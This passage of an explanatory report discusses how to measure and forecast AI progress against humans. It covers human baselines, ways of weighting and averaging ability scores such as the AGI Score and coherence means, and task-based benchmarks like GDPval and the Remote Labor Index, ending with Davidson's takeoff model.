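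One problem is that human baselines can come from small samples. *RAIL* (2026) is especially relevant to the share measure because it tests hearing-related abilities with a design based on CHC theory. Its baseline comes from 24 people who answered 100 questions each, which gives about 75 answers for each of 32 narrow abilities. If answers are marked right or wrong and people get 70% right, the margin of error on 75 answers is about 10 percentage points either way. It is probably wider in practice, because answers from the same person are not independent. A model that scored 75% on one of these abilities might therefore be above or below the human average.

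Human baselines borrowed from earlier studies can also make the comparison unfair. *CogArena* (2026), which gives AI agents interactive psychology experiments, takes most of its human figures from published studies in which people did somewhat different versions of the tasks. *CogArena* acknowledges that its visual recognition images are probably easier than the photographs in the original study. People would probably beat the published baseline on the new images, so the AI scores look better than they should.

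Better reporting would at least let forecasters spot such problems. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the developers recruited them and what resources they could use. It also requires developers to justify using a different summary statistic for people than for the model, such as comparing the model's average with the best human score.

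### A pass mark or a position among people

The AGI Score gives a system points for each narrow ability that a tester judges it to have. Burnell and colleagues instead want to know where the system would rank among people, and finding this out takes three stages.

Testers first give the system a broad set of tasks for each of the ten faculties. The tasks should isolate the faculty and range from easy ones to ones at the limits of human ability, and an independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results. The human sample then does the same tasks with the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools. Finally, the testers calculate an overall score on each faculty for every person and every system. They can simply combine the task scores, or use item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of test items and the ability of test takers together.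 The system's position on a faculty is the percentage of people it outperforms:

Position = 100 × (number of people with a lower score) / (number of people in the sample)

For example, a system that outscores 130 of 200 people at reasoning has a position of 65.

A system's percentile on each faculty is more informative than a pass or fail, but a forecaster who wants a share still has to choose a cutoff. Suppose a system's percentiles on the ten faculties are 99, 97, 92, 88, 81, 74, 66, 58, 41 and 12. It has matched 80% of the faculties if the cutoff is the median person, 30% if it is the 90th percentile and 10% if it is the 99th. Burnell and colleagues don't choose a cutoff for general AI. They describe a system below the median on any faculty as having a significant weakness, one above the median on all ten as matching at least half of the sample, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten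 as matching almost anyone in it. They considered requiring a system to equal the best person in the sample, but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

Extrapolating percentile positions with a straight line is also unreliable. If human scores follow a bell curve, rising from the 50th to the 60th percentile takes a quarter of a standard deviation, while rising from the 89th to the 99th takes 1.1, more than four times as much. A system whose scores improve at a constant rate will therefore move quickly through the middle percentiles and then appear to slow down.

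Burnell and colleagues name three main sources of uncertainty in these estimates. Prompts may be badly written or tasks too narrowly selected, which makes the results less informative. The test may not measure the intended faculty, because success depends on something else or the system saw the answers in training. AI systems also behave partly at random, so a system can get very different results when it repeats a task, particularly one with many steps.

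The size of the human sample adds to the uncertainty. With 200 people, a system at the median has a margin of error of about 7 percentile points either way, and only two people did better than a system at the 99th percentile. Recruiting more people would reduce this error, but repeating the AI tests would not. To help build the tests that Burnell and colleagues found missing, Google launched a public competition covering five abilities.

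### The model or the whole system

Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system partly because companies often do not disclose how their systems work, so outsiders may be unable to separate the model from the rest. Even if they could, testing the model alone would not show how the system performs in use. They add that the human brain also has distinct modules with different functions, yet intelligence tests assess it as a whole.

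A drawback of this approach, which they acknowledge, is that the intelligence they attribute to a model depends on its harness, the software around it that gives it tools, memory and instructions. They compare this to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. For forecasters, it means that the share of matched abilities can rise because engineers wrote better software around an unchanged model. That is real progress in what machines can do, but it may not continue at the same rate as progress in the models.

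Whether a machine has matched people can also depend on how much it is allowed to spend. On ARC-AGI-1, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues report that a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% at an estimated cost of $200 per task in late 2024, and 88% at an estimated $20,000. A later public version scored 53% on a medium setting. The average person scored 64.2%, according to ARC Prize, though on a different set of puzzles. A forecaster who used that average as the threshold would have given the preview a 1 at either cost and the public version a 0. With the panel's 98% as the threshold, both would have received a 0. ARC Prize also reports that its human testing cost about $17 per task, so a rule that required machines to match people at the same cost would have excluded the preview as well.

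Giving people the same tools as the machine makes the comparison fairer, but the human baseline may then include help from AI. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can build and improve AI agents, two people attempted each task and could use Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. The AI agent did worse than the better of the two on most tasks. *TasteVal* is stricter about AI help. An AI model writes the code for the human experts, but they may not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

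If the human baseline is people who use AI assistants, it rises whenever the assistants improve. A machine could then get much better at building software every year and never match the baseline, because the people would have similar machines to help them. This comparison helps show whether people still contribute anything. To measure a trend over several years, a forecaster needs to compare machines with people whose tools stay the same.

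### A moment or a long passage

In a count, each ability changes from unmatched to matched on a single date. AI Impacts (2020), a research group that studies the future of AI, looked at how long machines took to pass through the range of human performance on specific tasks.

| Task | Start | End | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human rating, 2006 | About 49 years |
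| Draughts | Respectable amateur, 1952 | World class, 1994 | About 40 years |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Superhuman, 2017 | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
| Classifying photographs | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 years |

Chess has the best data, though they are weak for the early years. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses Elo ratings, which are based on results between players. A beginner has a rating of about 800 and an average player about 1500, and the highest human rating on record is 2882. The paper dates machines' entry into this range to 1957, based on a chart in a 1999 book that gives a machine a rating of about 800 that year. AI Impacts could not find the source of that figure.

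The end date depends on the rule for "matched". Karnofsky's date for superhuman chess was 1997, the year IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. AI Impacts does not consider one match enough to show that Deep Blue was the stronger player, and so chose 2006, when a program called Rybka reached a rating of 2902. Kasparov's rating at the time was 2851. In the Elo system, a player's expected share of the points is

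Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

If human and computer ratings are comparable, Rybka's 51-point lead gives it an expected score of about 57%. The date differs by nine years depending on whether machines must win a match or have a higher rating. A forecaster who only required machines to beat an average player would have picked a date well before 1997.

The dates for Go are also approximate. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) gives only an upper limit for the start, because early programs rarely played in rated tournaments. It sets the end at 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. A version released that October won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten him, so 2017 is a reasonable date even if the May match was partly luck.

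Machines crossed the human range much faster in labelling photographs, but the human benchmarks rest on very few people. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) took its untrained standard from five people in the group and its circle of friends, who had a median error rate of 19% with five guesses per image. The trained standard was the 5.1% error rate of the better of two expert annotators. AlexNet, a neural network, beat the untrained standard in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%, and another network beat the trained standard in 2015 with about 4.5%. Nobody labels images competitively, so the best possible human performance may be much better than 5.1%, and the crossing may have taken longer than these three years.

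AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* uses several of these cases to argue against Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that the distance between a "village idiot" and Einstein is tiny on the full scale of possible minds. If it were tiny, AI should cross it quickly, but AI Impacts finds gradual progress over decades. It cautions that most of its examples are board games and that general intelligence may behave differently. The photographs are a reason to take that caution seriously.

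The choice of human baseline matters more when machines take longer to get from amateur to champion level. If that takes 40 years, two forecasters with different baselines can disagree by decades about when AI matched the ability, but if it takes three years, the disagreement hardly affects a forecast. A forecaster can record several dates for each ability, such as when machines passed a beginner, the median adult and the best specialist, and calculate a separate share for each baseline.

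### Human groups on Epoch's scale

General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* uses the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare AI models with groups of people across many benchmarks at once. The researchers collected published human scores on benchmarks that AI models had also taken and entered each group of people as if it were another model. They then drew a straight line through the scores of the top three AI models over time to estimate when AI passed each group.

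| Group | Capability score | When AI passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Average humans, such as crowd workers | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalists, educated in another field | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain experts, at PhD level or equivalent | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Top performers, such as elite mathematicians | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

On this estimate, AI takes less than five years to go from the level of average humans to that of top performers, which is much closer to the time it took with photographs than with chess. But the estimate covers only technical and scientific benchmarks. The researchers removed eight of the 38 benchmarks, including ARC-AGI and several tests of common sense, because they are easy for people and have historically been hard for AI. When the researchers kept all 38, average humans came out as more capable than domain experts.

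Missing data explain part of this odd result. Average people had mostly taken the common-sense tests, while skilled generalists had mostly taken difficult science tests. When the researchers assumed that more educated groups would score 100% wherever average people scored above 90%, most of the expert groups moved back above average humans. A deeper problem is that a single scale works only if people and machines find the same things difficult, and the jagged profile means they often don't. Removing the benchmarks that don't fit this condition makes the scale more coherent, but it also removes some of the abilities on which machines were furthest behind. The 2022 date therefore can't be used as the date when AI matched average humans on a full list of abilities.

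A reader objected that the labels are misleading because average humans, generalists and experts all still have jobs. The researchers replied that their claim is about how accurately models answer closed-ended benchmark questions, on which leading models do beat real experts working under time limits, not whether they can replace those experts at work. The reply is fair, but people can easily quote "AI has passed domain experts" without that qualification.

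The human data are also sparse, with only two to four scores for most groups. Two groups of experts took GPQA Diamond and scored 81.2% and 69.7%. The score for top performers rests on two results of 90%, one by a leading player on the GeoBench benchmark and one by a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad on a set of hard mathematics problems.

The October 2027 forecast has a 95% confidence interval from May 2027 to March 2028, but this interval doesn't account for error in the top performers' score of 4.53. The published dates imply that AI gains about 0.8 points a year, so an error of half a point in that score would move the forecast by about seven months, putting it outside the interval.

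## Weighting the abilities and adding them up

Hendrycks and colleagues add up points from ten domains to get one score. Each domain is worth up to 10 points, divided among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for theory of mind, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation (working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback). A tester tries tasks for each ability and awards all, some or none of its points. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks for induction and nothing for adaptation, for a total of 7 out of 10.

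The AGI Score is the sum of the ten domain totals. Unlike the marks in the share formula, a domain's mark can be a fraction between 0 and 1. Hendrycks and colleagues published these results:

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 2 |
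| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **AGI Score** | **27%** | **57%** | **30** |

Scores in three domains did not change. A third of the gain came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero because the testers judged that it could not process images or sound.

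Partial credit doesn't capture every improvement. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 70.8% on part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning on which people average 88.9%. GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, had scored 43.8%. GPT-5 still got none of the 2 points for visual reasoning, so the total doesn't reflect this large improvement.

These figures are for models from 2023 and 2025, and nobody appears to have published an AGI Score for a later one. In August 2026 the Hendrycks and colleagues project page still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* announced a dashboard that tracks progress towards AGI by this definition, but the announcement gives no new score. Adam Khoja, who worked on both the AGI Score and *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in his forecast, but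 he gave no score either. Other researchers still use the old table. For example, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) takes its scores for a frontier model from it.

### Equal weights and the alternatives

Hendrycks and colleagues weight every domain equally, at 10%, to prioritize breadth, and accept that other weights could be reasonable. The weights of individual abilities within the domains vary. Planning is worth 1 point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately. Avoiding made-up facts is worth 4 points, twice as much as all knowledge of science.

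To see how much the rule matters, write GPT-5's row as percentages of each domain: 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Their mean is 57%. Now suppose that knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics deserve three times the weight of the other domains. Those three add up to 290 and the other seven to 280, so the score is

(3 × 290 + 280) / (3 × 3 + 7) ≈ 72%

The next table applies this and several other rules to both models.

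| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean (the AGI Score) | 27% | 57% |
| Triple weight for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics | 39% | 72% |
| Triple weight for the three memory domains | 24% | 46% |
| Share of domains at 70% or more | 10% | 40% |
| Share of domains at 100% | 0% | 20% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% |
| Lowest domain | 0% | 0% |

With equal weights, the gap between the higher-scoring model and 100% is 1.4 times the gap between the two models. The ratio falls to 0.9 if the knowledge domains get triple weight and rises to 2.6 if the memory domains do. A forecaster who extends the trend would therefore get very different dates from the same test results, depending on the weights.

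The weights don't affect the end point, however. As long as every domain has some weight, a weighted mean reaches 100% only when every domain does. The weights matter for predicting when AI will get there, but much less for recognizing that it has. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims that AGI has arrived, notes that testers can still choose the weights and the rule for adding up. It nonetheless concludes that the systems tested in 2025 fall short, because the definition requires AI to match humans across the whole profile of abilities. That conclusion holds under any of these weightings.

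### Grounds for choosing weights

Equal weights make sense if the aim is breadth, because they keep a few well-tested skills from dominating the total. But they also make the total depend on how the list divides abilities. Splitting memory into storage and retrieval, for example, gives memory more weight than it would have as a single domain. Leaving a domain out gives it a weight of zero. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* sorts the domains into two components, acquired knowledge and reasoning, and omits sight and hearing because they fit neither. The mean score across the remaining eight domains is 34% for GPT-4 and 59% for GPT-5. Omitting the two domains barely changes GPT-5's score but reduces its gain over GPT-4 from 30 points to 25.

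Weights could instead reflect how often people use each ability. Most adults recall recent conversations every day but rarely need calculus, so long-term storage would count for more and mathematics for less, and GPT-5's score would probably fall. The OECD describes its indicators as covering skills relevant to "life and employment", which helps in choosing abilities to list but not in weighting them. Weighting by frequency would also undervalue abilities that people seldom need but that matter a great deal when they do, such as planning an escape from a burning building.

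Measures based on jobs use economic value for their weights because it can be calculated from wages and hours. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately avoid it, pointing out that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent. They also don't offer their score as a predictor of automation. Their choice fits a definition of AGI in terms of the mind, but a forecaster interested in the labour market would need different weights.

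A fourth ground for giving an ability more weight is that many others depend on it. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) uses a version of this argument for its own score of generality, which is also based on CHC theory. The paper gives sensory and motor skills half of the total, arguing that higher thought depends on perception and action. A chatbot with no body would score 50% even with full marks in every other domain. The AGI Score starts from the same theory but gives motor skills almost no weight.

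Dependence between abilities is hard to turn into numbers because test scores already reflect some of it. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that most complex tasks draw on several domains. Understanding a film takes sight, hearing and working memory, and a question about what someone else believes takes both reasoning and general knowledge. A system that is weak in an ability that others rely on can therefore lose points in several places.

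For example, two of the three reasoning points GPT-5 missed were for induction, and Khoja and Hiscott suspect that poor perception is the cause. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual pattern test, leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they got the puzzles as text descriptions instead of images. An engineer also found that enlarging the grids in ARC-AGI puzzles, without changing their logic, made models do much worse. If Khoja and Hiscott are right, weak vision lowers GPT-5's scores in reasoning and working memory as well as in visual processing, so the real weight of vision is well above 10%. Giving it extra weight because other abilities depend on it would count the same weakness again.

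### Letting one ability make up for another

Whatever the weights, an average lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. Under equal weights, a system with perfect scores in nine domains and no ability to reason gets 90%, the same as a system that scores 90% in all ten. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90% on their AGI Score but zero for long-term storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. Their formula adds up the domain scores, even though they compare the mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power.

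Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the plain mean with a family of means. If s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores, the generalized mean with exponent p is

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The generalized mean with exponent p is the ordinary mean at p = 1 and the harmonic mean at p = −1. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores. The lower the exponent, the more a weak score pulls down the result. A system that scores 50% in each of two domains and one that scores 90% and 10% both have an ordinary mean of 50%. The first system's result stays at 50% for every exponent, while the second's falls to 30% on the geometric mean and 18% on the harmonic mean.

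Fourati doesn't pick a single exponent. The proposed score is the average height of the curve M(p) as p runs from −1 to 1:

Coherence score = ½ × ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

Applied to the domain scores of Hendrycks and colleagues, the method gives these results:

| Exponent | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary mean) | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 16% |
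| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% |
| Coherence score | 7% | 24% |

Fourati quotes GPT-5's AGI Score as 58%, but the current version of the original paper gives 57%. The difference is too small to affect the argument.

GPT-5's geometric mean of 16% is more puzzling, because GPT-5 scored zero for long-term storage, and a single zero would normally make the geometric mean zero. The formula avoids this by replacing every zero with a tiny positive number, which Fourati describes as a minimal detectable competence. The published results are consistent with a value of one millionth of the human level, which is too small for a tester who awards whole points out of 10 to detect. If the value were 1% of the human level, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39% and its coherence score about 36%.

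The range of exponents also affects the score. Fourati chose −1 to 1 because lower exponents give almost every uneven system a score near zero, while an ordinary mean hides severe gaps. That compromise is reasonable, but so is averaging from 0 to 1, which would put GPT-5 at about 45%. The coherence score also weights the ten domains equally, so it raises the same questions about weights and adds two more choices.

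The geometric mean is also sensitive to the length of the list. When Fourati applied it to the narrow abilities inside each domain, GPT-5's auditory processing fell from 60% to nearly zero, although it had full marks for speech recognition. Reasoning fell from 70% to 19% with the original weights and to 5% with equal ones, because GPT-5 missed the single point for adaptation. Fourati takes this as a sign that even 24% is optimistic. It could equally be a reason to distrust the method, since anyone can push a score towards zero by dividing abilities finely enough to find one that the system lacks.

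Fourati supports the coherence scores by comparing them with results on hard benchmarks. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, closer to GPT-5's coherence score of 24% than to its ordinary mean of 58%. GPT-4 scored about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, close to its coherence score of 7%. These matches are weak evidence because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average over ten domains are in different units, and an easier benchmark would have matched the ordinary mean better.

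The case against plain averaging doesn't depend on those comparisons. Fourati also cites evidence that limits in working memory or processing speed can hold back people's reasoning. Averages work tolerably for people because their abilities are correlated, so somebody with a high average rarely lacks memory entirely. An AI system can have a high average and no memory, so its average can be misleading.

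Still, strength in one ability can partly make up for weakness in another. A model without long-term storage can keep an entire codebase in its context window, the text it can process at one time, and do useful work on it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this inefficient and expect it to fail when a task requires days or weeks of accumulated context. If they are right, the ordinary mean may be a fair summary for an afternoon's programming and the lowest score a better one for a job that lasts a month, so no single exponent would suit both.

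The coherence score is also very hard to extrapolate, because it can more than double when one domain rises above zero. Fourati simulated a successor to GPT-5 that reached 30% on storage and was otherwise unchanged. Applied to the current GPT-5 row, that change raises the ordinary mean from 57% to 60%, but it raises the coherence score from about 23% to about 54%. The jump may well reflect how useful some memory would be, but a forecaster could not predict its timing from earlier values of the score.

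### A profile without a total

Burnell and colleagues avoid these choices by proposing a profile with no total. Hendrycks and colleagues keep their total for convenience but recommend reporting the profile alongside it.

Unlike the total, a profile shows what kind of work remains. GPT-5's total is 57%, and Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary research and engineering to close most of the gaps behind the missing 43 points. They include GPT-5's tendency to make up facts among these, since Anthropic's Claude models made up facts far less often. The exception is long-term storage, which accounts for 10 of the missing points and which they think needs a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024. Those 10 points may take longer than the other 33 together.

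Without a total, a forecaster cannot say which of two systems is closer to general AI, unless one is at least as good in every domain. There is also no single curve to extend. The natural substitute is to forecast each domain separately and take the latest date, since general AI requires all of them. This needs no weights, but some domains may have no trend to extend. Storage scored 0 in both 2023 and 2025, so a linear forecast gives no date for reaching 100%.

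Ten separate forecasts are also hard to combine. Suppose each domain has a 90% chance of reaching the human level by some date. The chance that all ten do so is about 35% (0.9¹⁰) if the domains advance independently, but 90% if they always advance together. The forecaster no longer has to choose weights, but now has to estimate how closely progress in one domain is tied to progress in another.

Khoja and Hiscott examine the gaps in the profile one by one, but their forecast uses the total score. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model with an AGI Score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. With a threshold this high, strength in some domains can make up for only a little weakness in others. A system that stored no new memories could score at most 90%, and any system above 95% must earn more than half the available marks in every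 domain.

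## Counting jobs and work tasks instead of mental abilities

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, proposed counting jobs instead of abilities. His employment test measures progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of paid jobs that machines can perform acceptably. The sample jobs on his lecture slides range from financial examiner and computer programmer to receptionist and housekeeping cleaner. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) calls the employment test more demanding than the "robot college student test", which a robot passes by taking classes at a human university and getting a degree.

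Counting jobs avoids some of the problems with counting abilities. Governments already publish lists of occupations. Employers and customers judge work every day, so "acceptable" can mean that somebody would pay for the result. Weighting occupations by total wages also makes the measure less sensitive to how they are divided. If a statistician splits engineers into five occupations, the five together still earn what engineers earned before, so their total weight doesn't change.

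Nilsson wanted researchers to raise the fraction by building general-purpose systems that people could teach, rather than a separate machine for each job. The fraction alone doesn't distinguish the two approaches. A thousand specialised machines and one teachable system could both cover half of all jobs, but each further job would take a new engineering project under the first approach and only instruction under the second. A forecaster would therefore expect the fraction to grow very differently in the two cases.

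### From jobs to tasks

Machines often take over part of a job and leave the rest to people, so later measures mostly count tasks. Many of these measures draw on O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation and rates their relevance, importance and frequency. A forecaster can weight each task by its economic value, calculated as the hours people spend on it multiplied by their hourly wage. The share is the value of the tasks that machines can do divided by the value of all tasks.

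Suppose an economy has three workers, each with a 40-hour week:

| Worker | Task | Hours | Value | Can a machine do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receptionist, $20 an hour | Answering enquiries | 25 | $500 | Yes |
| Receptionist | Greeting visitors | 15 | $300 | No |
| Programmer, $50 an hour | Writing code | 20 | $1,000 | Yes |
| Programmer | Agreeing with users what to build | 20 | $1,000 | No |
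| Roofer's helper, $20 an hour | Carrying materials | 30 | $600 | No |
| Roofer's helper | Cleaning up | 10 | $200 | No |

Machines can do work worth $1,500 out of $3,600, so the share by value is 42%. It is 38% by hours and 33% by number of tasks. It is zero by Nilsson's original count, because no machine can do a whole job.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

*GDPval*, a benchmark from OpenAI, applies the task approach to office work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). From each sector, they generally took the five predominantly digital occupations with the highest total wages. They counted an occupation as predominantly digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of it, weighting tasks by their O*NET ratings. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations, who include lawyers, software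 developers, registered nurses and concierges, together earn about $3 trillion a year.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and supplied a finished piece of work for each task. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker must prepare a price quotation for a potential client. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

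OpenAI based its headline results on 220 of the tasks. Experts in the relevant occupation compared unlabeled work from the machine and the human, though Grok's work sometimes included its name. The main result is the win-or-tie rate, the percentage of comparisons in which the expert rated the machine's work at least as good as the human's. Human graders agreed with one another 71% of the time.

When the benchmark launched in 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, had a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, February 2026) reported 74% for GPT-5.2 Pro, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* later reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5.

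A machine as good as the human experts would have a win-or-tie rate well below 100%. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons, tied 14% and lost 26%. Two equally good experts who also tied 14% of the time would each win 43% and lose 43%, for a rate of 57%. A machine could reach 100% only if its work never lost to an expert's, and ordinary experts could not achieve that either.

The series is also hard to continue. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives no win-or-tie rate for its new models, only Elo ratings from GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol leads GPT-5.5 by 254 points, which would mean an expected score of about 81% against it under the usual Elo formula. But Brand and Burnham point out that GDPval-AA compares models only with each other. The ratings therefore show that the newer model is better, but forecasters can't use them to add it to the earlier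 curve.

The Remote Labor Index measures work that freelancers do online. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) used the categories of Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, because they found O*NET better suited to long-term occupations. They bought most of the projects from the people who had done them. One project is a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a voiceover that the client supplied.

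The final 240 projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. On average, they took people 28.9 hours and cost $633, though the median cost was $200. Human evaluators compare the machine's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the machine's work is acceptable and at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues also add up the dollar value of the projects a machine completes. Dividing that sum by the total value of all the projects, $143,991, would give a share by value, in which a few expensive projects count for much more than the typical one.

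The best system at launch completed 2.5% of the projects. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The AI research newsletter Import AI (2026) gives 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project.

Better software around the models probably accounts for some of this rise. According to Brand and Burnham, the first tests had a one-hour limit and little of the relevant software installed. The July tests allowed up to 24 hours, provided more than 30 professional applications, and added a second AI agent that criticized the work until the first agent fixed it.

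| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | 44 occupations | 23 categories of freelance work |
| Number of tasks | 1,320, with 220 used for the headline results | 240 |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Who judges | Experts in the occupation | Trained evaluators and subject experts |
| Best result at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

### Why the two shares differ

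GPT-5.5 matches people on most of the work in GDPval and on hardly any in the Remote Labor Index, probably mainly because the two benchmarks test different kinds of work. Brand and Burnham describe GDPval as mostly research and writing that produces text or office documents. The Remote Labor Index consists largely of design, video, audio and 3D modelling, which are harder for models. This is partly because evaluators need to inspect the results in a web viewer, so Mazeika and colleagues excluded several kinds of work, including back-end programming, which is among the work machines do best.

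The standards differ too. An expert comparing two reports can prefer the machine's despite a flaw, while a client may reject an entire video because of one bad scene. For an architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a good-looking picture of a bathroom, but the underlying 3D model was malformed. A judge would have to open the model in the right software to notice. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing human judges with an AI, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the 6.25% that humans accepted. Even that lenient rate is far below GPT-5.5's result on GDPval, so strict judging can't fully explain the gap.

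Brand and Burnham also attribute the low scores partly to the length of the freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety's later results are evidence against this, because success rates did not fall as human working time rose. Models could take minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music.

If GDPval represented half of all work and the Remote Labor Index the other half, GPT-5.5's overall share would be about 46%. The share would rise to 77% if GDPval represented nine tenths. Neither benchmark shows which mix is right. GDPval selects occupations by wages but includes the same number of tasks for each, and the Remote Labor Index's automation rate counts a $50 freelance project the same as a $5,000 one.

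The rule for counting partial success can also greatly change a system's result on a single benchmark. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which tests AI on 122 professional tasks from 55 sub-industries, the leading system, Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 45.9% of the tasks but scores 77.4%. The higher figure presumably includes credit for unfinished work. An employer might value a nearly complete spreadsheet, but someone would still have to work out what was missing.

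### Davidson's interval from 20% to 100%

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, measures how quickly AI might transform the economy using the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, weighted by their economic value in 2020. Davidson estimates how many years this share will take to rise from 20% to 100%, a period he calls the takeoff.

"Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their software and workflows to AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. Automating a task also requires enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does it. Cognitive tasks include everything that people could do remotely, as well as the mental parts of physical jobs, such as a plumber working out what is wrong with a pipe. Unlike Nilsson, Davidson allows many narrow systems to reach 100% together,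 and he thinks this reading suits his model better.

He admits that starting at 20% is fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes, such as self-driving vehicles, could bring the share to 5%, and AI might already be transforming the world at 50%. He estimates that the world economy produces about $100 trillion a year and that about half of that goes to labour, so 20% of the work is worth roughly $10 trillion.

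The forecast depends on how much more effective compute the later AI would need. Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times as much, with anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. He regards the evidence as weak and combines several rough arguments:

| Starting point | Argument | Increase in effective compute |
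|---|---|---|
| Language models | GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and two more improvements of that size might be enough | About 100,000 times |
| Brains | A brain ten times as big might add 120 IQ points, and a model ten times as big might need 100 times the training compute | About 100 times |
| Length of tasks | Some work may require training on tasks that last a month instead of ten seconds | More than 100,000 times |
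| Difficulty of partial automation | If fitting AI into part of a job is hard, AI may need to be nearly general before it can readily do even 20% of the work | Less than otherwise |

Davidson's estimate from brains extrapolates far from a small correlation. Data suggest that a 10% bigger brain goes with about five more IQ points, and he repeats that step until the brain is ten times as big. He notes that this also ignores the possibility that an AI's abilities may be uneven, which would let a limited AI automate many tasks early and lengthen the interval.

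In a simple calculation, human investment raises effective compute by about half a factor of ten each year, so the 10,000-fold increase (four factors of ten) takes eight years. A more careful model of investment gives 12 years. Letting AI speed up research and economic growth reduces this to about five years. When Davidson runs the model many times with different plausible values for its assumptions, the median falls to about three years. His own estimate is also three years, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years.

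The speed-up in the model comes from a formula that also shows why equal steps in the share can have unequal effects. If AI automates a share s of tasks and does at least as much of each as people did, people can concentrate on the rest, and output rises by a factor of at least

1 / (1 − s)

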